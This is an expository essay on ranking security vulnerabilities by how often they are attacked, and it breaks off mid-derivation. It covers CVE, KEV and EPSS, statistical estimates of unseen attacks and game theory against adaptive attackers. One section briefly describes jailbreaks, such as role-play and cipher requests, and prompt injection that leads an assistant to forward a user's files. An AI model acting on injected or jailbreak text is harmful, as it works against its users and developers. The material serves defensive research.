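# Ranking AI vulnerabilities by observed frequency when attackers adapt to defenses

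## What it means to rank vulnerabilities by how often they are attacked

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to do something the system's owner did not intend. Vulnerability prioritization means deciding which of these flaws to repair first. Defenders can start with the flaws that would do the most damage, or with the machines most exposed to the internet. They can also count how often attackers have tried each flaw and repair the most attacked first.

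This last rule, frequency ranking, is appealing because it rests on what attackers have actually done. But an attack that nobody has recorded counts as zero however much harm it would cause, and attackers may change their methods once a defender has blocked the usual ones. Every ranking rule produces errors, so the question is whether this rule's errors consistently run in one direction.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

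Defenders have to rank vulnerabilities because they find more than they can fix, and that gap widened quickly in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count by The Register that put the year's publicly disclosed software flaws above 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler date the surge from April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos found.

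Part of the growth comes from how flaws are reported. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, warns that reporting practices differ widely between organizations. The Linux project, for example, gained the power to number its own flaws in February 2024 and then issued identifiers for thousands of old bug fixes. But the growth still creates real work for the people who must fix the flaws. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites an estimate that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities in a month. Repair is expensive because a company must test each patch against its own software before installing it, and some flaws require manual changes.

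According to the same paper, defenders have observed attackers exploiting only about 5% of vulnerabilities. Mell and Spring note that if the 16% that companies fix always included that 5%, there would be no problem. The surge in published flaws in 2026 has, if anything, strengthened the case for ranking. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's threat intelligence unit showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release carried 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. A team that treated all 1,415 as equally urgent would put nearly all its effort into flaws that attackers weren't exploiting.

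The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product lists that help others rank published flaws. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. Since April 15, 2026, they have promptly analyzed only selected flaws. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), the priorities include flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and those in federal systems or critical software. NIST acknowledges that these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

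### From an attack log to a repair queue

An attack log is a record of the attacks that a defender's sensors, filters or reporting channels have detected. A simple example is Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software exploitation. It uses data from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers, to chart the flaws that someone tried to exploit in a given week and the traffic each one drew. In the first week of September 2026, the chart included a flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit with an identifier from 2017. Attackers can keep trying old flaws for years, which matters to defenders who still run the affected software.

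To turn such a log into a queue, a security team sorts the detected events into classes, counts the events in each class over some period, ranks the classes, and works down the list until time or money runs out. Each step involves a choice. For example, the team can count attempts, successful attacks or distinct victims, and the three may give different rankings. Honeypot traffic measures attempts, and one automated scanner can make many thousands of them without harming anybody.

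The classes in the ranking depend on which attacks the sensors can tell apart. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem with exploitation records gathered from four security data providers. Common web application flaws rarely have their own detection signatures, because one general signature catches the whole family. An attack on a particular web flaw can therefore set off an alarm without being added to that flaw's count.

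Security teams rarely build the whole apparatus themselves. They share four tools, which differ in how much they rely on observed attacks.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list of known software and hardware vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier that vendors, customers and scanners use to refer to the same flaw. A flaw can be listed whether or not anyone has attacked it.

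The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. It does not use attack counts. The National Vulnerability Database's guide, *Vulnerability Metrics*, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", though many organizations have used it as one.

A known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list catalogs flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. The best-known list, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), held 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs in December 2024. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) point out in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* that such a catalog records exploitation only after it happens and may miss undisclosed targeted attacks.

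The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its developers train the model on data from security companies' sensors and update the scores daily. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version that covers more than 318,000 CVEs.

A KEV list is in effect a frequency ranking with two grades, never recorded and recorded at least once. EPSS forecasts which vulnerabilities will have attacks recorded in the next month. The word "observe" in its definition matters because the model learns from attacks that sensors caught and predicts attacks that sensors will catch. Mell and Spring, whose metric builds on EPSS, accept the same limit: "we cannot measure what we cannot see".

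Current advice combines these tools. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) tells defenders to patch everything on CISA's KEV list immediately and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, which turns thousands of open CVEs into "a manageable queue". CISA (2026) now requires federal agencies to consider whether the public can reach the affected machine, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Both schemes move a flaw up the queue when an attack on it is recorded, but neither ranks purely by frequency, and CISA's gives some weight to harm. Measurements of how well the tools pick out the flaws that attackers go on to exploit vary with the tool and the threshold.

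### Why weaknesses in AI systems are harder to count

Two kinds of attack on AI models have no close equivalent in this machinery. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. The user might ask for weapon instructions as dialogue in a novel, or write the request in a cipher. In a prompt injection, an attacker makes the model act against its user by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. An assistant asked to summarize the page might then forward the user's files.

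Software defenders can count attacks on each vulnerability because they share a list of identifiers. Jailbreaks have no comparably accepted list, so two developers can log the same trick under different names, or use one name for different tricks. A company may file a CVE for a flaw in a particular product that involves prompt injection, but the underlying weakness is not specific to that product. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read.

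A frequency ranking of AI weaknesses depends partly on how the analyst groups the attacks. A software exploit usually has to reach a specific piece of faulty code, but an attacker can phrase a jailbreak in endless ways, so somebody has to decide which phrasings belong together. Suppose a chatbot developer's log for one month contains 600 role-play jailbreaks and 400 that use ciphers, which puts role-play first. If an analyst splits the role-play cases into fictional characters (250), staged debates (200) and imaginary computer terminals (150), ciphers move to first place, even though the attacks are the same.

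Repairs are also less definite for AI models than for ordinary software. When a software maker corrects a faulty line of code, customers who install the patch can normally consider that flaw fixed. Training a model to refuse role-play jailbreaks may only make them succeed less often, and a new phrasing may bring the success rate back up. The weakness therefore stays in the queue after the repair, and the developer can't tell from the log alone how much more work on it would achieve.

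### Three kinds of attack that a log can miss

A count of zero, or close to it, can have quite different causes.

A novel attack is a type of attack that no defender has recorded yet. Prompt injection was novel until 2022, when researchers first described it publicly, so earlier logs had no category for it.

A rare attack is a known kind of attack that seldom occurs. For example, a typical company may go many years without anyone sabotaging its build pipeline, the system that turns source code into a finished program. According to Anthropic's guidance, this attack is still worth guarding against because an attacker who can insert code at that stage doesn't need to find a vulnerability.

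A withheld attack is one that someone can carry out but is saving for later. For example, an intelligence service might find a flaw in a common make of router, build a working exploit and set it aside for a war. If the service uses the exploit before the manufacturer has a fix, the flaw becomes a zero-day, but no log will contain the attack until it is used.

Collecting more data helps defenders count rare attacks, because a longer log, or one that many companies pool, will eventually contain some. It helps much less with novel and withheld attacks. Defenders cannot count a novel attack before it has happened to someone, and a withheld attack is missing from the logs because the attacker has chosen not to use it, so even a decade without one is no evidence that the exploit does not exist. These categories also overlap, since an attacker may well withhold an attack because it is novel.

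Past attack counts are at least a fair guide to future attacks when the attacker is stationary, meaning it chooses methods without regard to the defense. An adaptive attacker changes methods in response to the defense, so when a team uses attack frequencies to decide what to fix first, its fixes change those frequencies.

### When a ranking systematically underweights an attack

Expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do. For attacks that recur, the yearly rate takes the place of the probability. What matters to a defender is the part of this loss that a repair would remove. Write *r* for the true number of attacks of some class per year, *L* for the average loss from each, and *f* for the fraction of that loss which the repair prevents. Then

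preventable expected loss per year = *r* × *L* × *f*.

If a vulnerability is attacked *r* times a year on average and the log records a share *d* of those attacks, the average yearly count is *d* × *r*. So a frequency ranking leaves out the size of the loss and the effect of the repair, but it depends on how easy the attack is to detect, which is irrelevant to both.

A ranking systematically underweights a class of attack when it places the class lower than its share of preventable expected loss warrants and more data of the same kind would not correct the error. The second condition excludes errors due to chance. For example, if a class usually produces 60 incidents a year but produced only 40 last year, a few more years of logging will correct its rank. More logging will not correct the rank if each incident causes a hundred times the loss of other incidents, or if the sensors cannot detect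 the incidents.

An invented example with three classes shows the effect. In it, each repair costs the same and prevents the whole loss, and the log records every attack.

| Class | Incidents in the log this year | True yearly rate | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year | Place by frequency | Place by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | $1,000 | $0.9 million | 1 | 2 |
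| B | 90 | 90 | $5,000 | $0.45 million | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | $10 million | $2 million | 3 | 1 |

Ranking the classes by frequency gives the order A, B, C, while ranking them by expected loss gives C, A, B. Class A accounts for 91% of the entries in the log but only 27% of the expected loss, while class C accounts for none of the entries and 60% of the loss. A team that ranked by frequency and had money for one repair would choose A and forgo $1.1 million a year on average. The team might never notice, because at a rate of 0.2 incidents a year, about four years in five pass without a class C incident, and in those years A looks like the correct choice.

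Multiplying each count by the loss per incident works for A and B, whose rates can be estimated from the log, but not for C, because zero times $10 million is still zero. A much longer log would help only if the counts were also multiplied by loss. If attackers kept to the same methods for a century, the log would hold about 90,000 incidents of A, 9,000 of B and 20 of C. The raw counts would still give the order A, B, C, so the error is systematic. Multiplying those counts by loss would give the right order.

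This reasoning relies on C's rate of 0.2 incidents a year, which the example stipulates but a defender would not know. C should rank first if its true rate is above 0.09 a year (one incident in about 11 years) and last if it is below 0.045 (one in about 22). A year without an incident is likely in either case, so one year's log contains almost no information about which is true. The defender can't simply assume the worst either. Anyone can imagine a $10 million attack and assign it a rate of 0.2, and a team that accepted every such estimate would never get to the 900 incidents that do happen.

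## What attack logs can say about attacks nobody has recorded

Statisticians have methods for estimating how common an attack is even when a log contains few or no examples of it. These methods treat the log as a sample of all attacks, and they work best when the attacker is stationary, meaning that the mix of attacks doesn't change over time.

### Correcting for attacks that sensors miss

The average number of attacks in a log is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with each of two methods, and the defender's sensors catch 90% of the first and 5% of the second. The log will contain about 900 attacks using the first method and 50 using the second. A frequency ranking would treat the first method as 18 times as common, although attackers use both equally. A second year of data would bring the totals to about 1,800 and 100,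 leaving the ratio unchanged.

A defender who knows the detection probabilities can correct the counts by dividing each one by its probability. For example, 900 / 0.9 and 50 / 0.05 both give 1,000. The second estimate is rougher because chance alone would typically move the count of 50 by about 7, and the estimate by about 140. Uncertainty about the 5% detection probability is a bigger problem. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, 50 logged attacks could mean 500 to 2,500 attempts.

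Defenders cannot settle this from the log, because it has no record of what the sensors missed. They have to measure detection separately, for example by launching harmless test attacks and counting how many set off an alarm. They can do that only for attacks they know how to imitate. The same formula applies to the sensor data behind EPSS and to AI providers' own logs.

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily and many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulatory guidance advises against using these reporting rates to classify how common a side effect is.

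### What a count of zero rules out

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three when a trial turns up no cases of some side effect. It works for attacks too. Suppose an attack occurs in each session with probability *p*, independently of the other sessions. The chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make this chance just 5%:

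(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

A chatbot developer who watches 3,000 sessions without seeing a certain attack can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one session in 1,000. That may be good enough for a small service, but over 100 million sessions, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 attacks.

This calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every attack. If the sensors detect only 5% of attacks, 3,000 sessions with no recorded attack rule out only rates above 2%, or two million attacks in 100 million sessions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no side effects how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

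The one-year log in the earlier example was too short to show where class C, the $10 million attack, belonged in the queue. Class C belonged at the top if its true rate was above 0.09 a year and at the bottom if it was below 0.045. Under the rule, one year without an incident gives an upper bound of three a year. Showing with 95% confidence that C does not belong at the top would take 33 years without an incident, and showing that it belongs at the bottom would take 67. A hundred similar companies that pooled their logs could collect 100 company-years in a single year, provided that attacks on them were independent of one another.

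The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of an event that was never observed, but it doesn't estimate that rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make side effects that never appeared in a trial look more common than they are. To rank an attack with a count of zero, a security team needs evidence from outside the log, such as how difficult the attack is and who would want to carry it out.

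### Estimating the share of attacks that are new

A defender can't use the rule of three for a novel attack, because the rule requires naming the attack first. But the defender can still estimate the chance that the next attack will be of a type missing from the log.

The standard estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of an unseen type comes from Good (1953), *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, which credits the formula to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches *N* animals at random, the chance that the next one will belong to a new species is approximately *n*₁/*N*, where *n*₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. Similarly, if a log of 10,000 attacks contains 50 types that occur only once, that chance is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

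To see why, imagine removing one attack from the log at random and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It will, unless that attack was the only one of its type, which is true of 50 of the 10,000 attacks. The next attack to arrive is in almost the same position, so the chance that its type is missing from the log is about 50 in 10,000. If attackers make another million attempts with the same mix of methods, about 5,000 should be of types that the present log lacks.

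The estimate can be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an error bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 for independent samples. With 10,000 attacks and 95% confidence, the bound is about five percentage points, ten times the estimate itself. Reducing it to half a point would require about a million attacks. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the bound holds for every possible mix of attack types.

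Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to software security. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Böhme ran one on an image-processing library and treated each path through the library's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and the first crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

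In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) extended the method to failures of AI systems. A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will be wrong more often than the usual error margin implies, so they derived a bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to reach even a fairly weak assurance, 95% confidence that a new kind of failure would turn up in fewer than 10% of sessions.

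The number of one-off types, like a frequency ranking, depends on how the analyst groups attacks. Li and colleagues suggest one definition that is useful for a repair queue, which counts a failure as unseen if the fixes already in place would not address it. Under this definition, a reworded jailbreak is unseen only if it gets past the existing filter.

A type of attack that the sensors cannot catch never appears in the log, so it has no effect on the estimate, and the 0.5% refers only to the next attack that the defender *notices*. When Li and colleagues used an imperfect automated judge to label failures, their guarantee held only if every true failure had some chance of being checked against the correct label.

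### Why a small unseen share can matter

Losses from cyber incidents are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. An unseen share of 0.5% could therefore matter, though it would be negligible if all attacks caused about the same loss.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each affected several organizations. They measured size by the number of victims because insurance claims do not show the full economic loss. An incident ten times as large was one-seventh to one-fifth as likely. If losses grow in proportion to victims, each tenfold increase in size adds 1.4 to 2 times as much expected loss as the previous one.

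*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a similar pattern in data breaches. The probability that a breach exposed at least *V* people's identities fell in proportion to 1/*V*^0.7, so a breach at least ten times as large was about a fifth as likely. Because the exponent is below 1, the average loss keeps rising as more breaches are recorded. Observing for twice as long multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, because the longer period is more likely to include a giant breach.

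The pattern must end somewhere, since a breach cannot expose more identities than exist. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that two curves fit the sizes of hacking breaches since 2014 equally well. One had a hard upper limit, and the other was a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than a power law. The choice of curve matters most at sizes nobody has observed, which is a reason for caution about Henderson and colleagues' forecast that an event 100 times larger than any in their data will occur about once in 206 years.

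Heavy tails mean that the average loss per incident in a short log is usually too low, because most short logs contain no giant incident. They also mean that the 0.5% of attacks that are of unseen types could account for much of the expected loss. If these attacks cost 199 times as much on average as familiar ones, they account for half of it. At 1,000 times as much, they account for 83%. But none of these studies shows that unseen types of attack do cost more, and one of the largest incidents in the insurance data was CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which was not an attack. Defenders therefore can't dismiss the 0.5%, but they need separate evidence about harm before giving unseen types of attack higher priority.

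### Forecasting from near misses

The estimates so far use only whether an attack occurred, but AI developers can sometimes also measure how close an attempt came to succeeding. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in many thousands of tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted output.

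One forecasting method starts with a small test of perhaps 1,000 requests and estimates the probability *p* that each one elicits the harmful output. It converts each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest is a one-in-500 score, and so on. Plotted against the logarithm of this rarity, the scores tend to lie near a straight line. Extending the line to one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 requests, even if no request in the test succeeded.

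Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each request. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

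The forecasts assume that test requests and deployment requests come from the same distribution. The simulated adversaries did not adapt, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may adjust their requests to the model.

Later tests gave mixed results even without adaptive attackers. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

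The method can underestimate risk if the line bends upward beyond the test data, or if the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A developer with a million test prompts would probably never see one of these, so the ten highest test scores would describe only ordinary prompts. After release, about 100 of the dangerous prompts would turn up among ten billion.

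Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

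They then randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a simulated deployment, and found that the test set reliably predicted the worst cases in the deployment. This was an easier problem, though, because the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and with 25 rewordings of each original request, nearly every request would have had versions in both.

### When frequency is a sound guide

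A frequency ranking is exactly right if the attacker's behavior doesn't change over time, the sensors detect every class of attack equally well, incidents of every class cause the same loss, and every repair is equally effective. Preventable expected loss is then proportional to the logged count, so ranking by either gives the same order.

The conditions don't have to hold exactly. If one class has ten times as many logged attacks as another, ranking by frequency puts the two in the right order unless differences in loss, detection and repair together favor the second class by more than a factor of ten. In the earlier example, class A had ten times as many incidents as class B, and each B incident caused five times the loss, so A was correctly ranked above B. Ranking by frequency probably works best among common automated attacks, where the counts are large and the losses are small and fairly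 similar.

The Good–Turing estimate can also support relying on the log. If 0.5% of future attacks will be of unseen types, the defender already knows the types of the other 99.5%. And a team can check a ranking based on counts against the next year's counts, which it usually cannot do with a ranking based on imagined scenarios.

### What changes when attackers choose their moves

Each of these estimates needs something to stay the same between the past and the future, and an adaptive attacker can change it.

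| Estimate | What it needs | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Count divided by detection probability | A known and steady detection probability | Switch to versions of the attack that the sensors miss |
| Rule of three | Independent trials with a constant probability | Withhold the attack, then use it on many targets at once |
| Good–Turing | Random draws from a fixed mix of types | Look for new types once the old ones stop working |
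| Average loss from past incidents | Future losses that follow the same distribution | Pick the targets and moments that do the most damage |
| Forecast by Jones and colleagues | Deployment requests that resemble the test requests | Search for requests unlike any that the developer tested |

Adaptation most clearly undermines the Good–Turing estimate. If the mix of attack types is fixed, the chance that the next attack is of an unseen type cannot rise as the log grows, so an upper bound that holds today will still hold tomorrow. The method of Li and colleagues depends on this. They write that the problem "would be hopeless" if the probability could change arbitrarily from one observation to the next, because past observations would carry no information about the next one. Their method can correct for a shift in the mix of tasks if the tester knows how much more or less common each task has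 become. Testers who choose the tasks know this, but defenders rarely know how much their attackers' mix has changed.

Fuzzers give some idea of how large the error can be. Many of them learn as they run by keeping the inputs that reached new code and varying them. Böhme had found the Good–Turing estimate reasonably accurate for one such fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" for fuzzers of this kind, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. The fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk fell to the estimated level.

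A human attacker who learns from blocked attempts could cause the same kind of error, since the log records what the attacker did before learning. The size of the error would depend partly on what the attacker gains by switching methods, and attack counts alone do not measure that gain.

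## What theory predicts when attackers respond to the ranking

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security relied on probabilistic risk assessment to decide which possible terrorist attacks to guard against. Engineers had developed the method for nuclear reactor accidents. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that it goes wrong when the threat is a person. The version they criticize multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. This product is close to the expected loss defined earlier, so their objection applies to rankings by expected loss as well as rankings by raw frequency.

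### An estimate that the attacker can use

The argument's first premise is that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what the defender knows. The second is that they can know the defender's ranking, or at least the defenses that result from it. The probability of a terrorist attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can depend on the defender's own estimate of it.

Such an estimate can become wrong because attackers respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the two attacks ranked most likely never happen, whatever order the experts choose.

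An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea which attack would work might pick the one that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. A ranking drawn at random would then be as accurate as one made by experts. So the same ranking can be right or wrong depending on how the attacker uses it, and the experts can't fix this by studying the five attacks more carefully.

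Keeping the ranking secret prevents the attacker from using it, but the attacker may still know more than the defender. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and success with either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting its target heavily.

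But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Protecting B's target heavily saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting both targets lightly saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker's research could shift the probabilities only slightly, the attacker would still prefer B whatever the research found, and concentrating protection on B's target would be correct.

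Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender has data on two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were much more skilled than others.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
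| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Attack A ranks first by both attempts and successes, but B is about twice as likely to succeed for either group. A has the higher overall success rate only because nearly all the elite attackers chose it. If the defender blocked A completely and everyone switched to B, with each group's success rate on B unchanged, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,030. With real data, even a defender who could tell the two groups apart couldn't establish the 91% success rate from only 11 attempts.

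Brown and Cox conclude that defenders should hedge. For each attack, the defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, instead of settling on one. The defender then picks the defense whose worst expected loss is smallest.

### The defense of probabilistic methods

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had defended probabilistic methods for terrorism and written that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards or engineered systems. Ezell and Collins (2011) replied to the criticism in *Letter to the Editor* that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They also objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at the scale of real terrorism analysis.

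In a published reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) wrote that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. The toy examples can refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough, but they don't show how often the standard method fails in practice.

Ezell and Collins had cited the targets of a US military system for forecasting political crises, which were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. The reply cites an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models could come close to both targets using little more than past events and a few fixed facts, such as a country's population. A model that used only past events could also score well, but it "will miss every new onset and cessation of conflict". Similarly, a frequency ranking can look accurate year after year because most attacks repeat, even if it misses new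 ones.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the example of plans A and B, a defender who knows that the attacker can research B can calculate the 60% and 40% with ordinary probability theory. Brown and Cox accept this and recommend modeling what the attacker may learn. They object to assigning each attack a fixed probability and leaving out the decision that produces it.

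Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, show how a defender can model an attacker's decision. The defender assumes that the attacker will choose whichever option looks best to the attacker, then describes the attacker's possible goals and beliefs with probability distributions. The defender draws repeatedly from these distributions and estimates each attack's probability as the share of draws in which it is the attacker's best option. If the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do, the defender has to model that expectation too, and perhaps what it is based on, continuing until the defender has no more information to use.

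This approach doesn't assume, as game theory commonly does, that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. But its results depend on how accurately the defender models the attacker, and the defender's list of the attacker's options is likely to omit novel attacks.

### Spending against chance and spending against an adversary

A defender who knows exactly how much damage each attack would do should still spend differently against an adversary than against chance. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to divide a limited budget among sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where spending has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the worst-off site if the threat is an adversary. Both answers differ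 from the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion to risk.

Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 10 at one site and 8 at another, and each of four units of budget reduces the loss at either site by 1. In the past, 80% of attacks have hit the second site. If attacks continue to hit the sites at random in these proportions, the defender does best by spending all four units on the second site, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. But an adversary who saw this would attack the first site and cause a loss of 10. Spending three units on the first site and one on the second limits the loss to 7 at either site, which is the best the defender can guarantee. Splitting the budget in proportion to past attacks, with 0.8 units for the first site and 3.2 for the second, gives an expected loss of 5.7 if attacks are random and a loss of 9.2 against the adversary, so it is not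 the best choice in either case.

### A game with two targets

The same conflict appears when a defender can guard only one of two targets in each round. An attack on an unguarded target does 10 units of damage if it is target 1 and 4 if it is target 2. An attack on a guarded target does no damage. The log records every attack. A defender who ranks by frequency guards the target with more logged attacks, or target 1 if the counts are equal.

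An attacker who can see the guard hits the other target. In the first round the counts are equal, so the guard is on target 1 and the attacker hits target 2, for a loss of 4. Target 2 now has one more attack than target 1, so the guard moves there and the attacker hits target 1, for a loss of 10. The counts are then equal again and the cycle repeats, with an average loss of 7 a round. An attacker who can't see the guard can do the same if they know the rule and remember the past attacks, because they can predict where the guard will be.

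A defender who ignored the log and always guarded target 1 would lose only 4 a round. Multiplying each count by the harm of a hit ranked classes A, B and C correctly in the earlier example, but here it lowers the average loss only from 7 to about 5.7, because the attacker can still predict which target will be guarded.

The defender can do better by being unpredictable. If the guard's position depends on a coin flip that the attacker can't see, attacks on target 1 cost 5 on average and attacks on target 2 cost 2, so the attacker picks target 1. A more careful choice of odds removes the attacker's preference. Let *p* be the probability that the guard is on target 1. An attack on target 1 then costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on target 2 costs 4*p*. These are equal when

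10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 5/7.

Either attack now causes an average loss of 20/7, or about 2.86, even if the attacker knows the odds. If the attacker could see the guard's position before committing to a target, the average loss would double to about 5.7, and always guarding target 1 would be better.

This solution also includes an estimate of attack frequencies that stays accurate when the defender acts on it. If the attacker hits target 1 with probability 2/7 and target 2 with probability 5/7, the defender loses the same amount wherever the guard is, so neither side can gain by changing its odds. The log then contains two and a half times as many attacks on target 2 as on target 1, but the guard should spend two and a half times as long on target 1, so ranking the targets by frequency puts them in the wrong order. Attacks on target 2 are more common because the defender is usually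 guarding target 1, which matters more.

### How likely the adaptive attacker has to be

The frequency rule does much better against a stationary attacker. Suppose the attacker hits target 2 nine times in ten, whatever the defender does. Target 2 soon has the most attacks in the log, so the guard stays at target 2. After that, only the one attack in ten that hits target 1 causes a loss, so the average loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

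| Defender's rule | Average loss to the adaptive attacker | Average loss to the stationary attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the target with more logged attacks | 7 | 1 |
| Always guard target 1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 2.3 |
| Guard target 1 with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Now suppose the defender has to choose a rule without knowing which attacker is out there. If *q* is the probability of facing the adaptive one, the frequency rule loses 7*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 6*q* on average, while the 5/7 mix loses 20/7 in either case. The two are equal when

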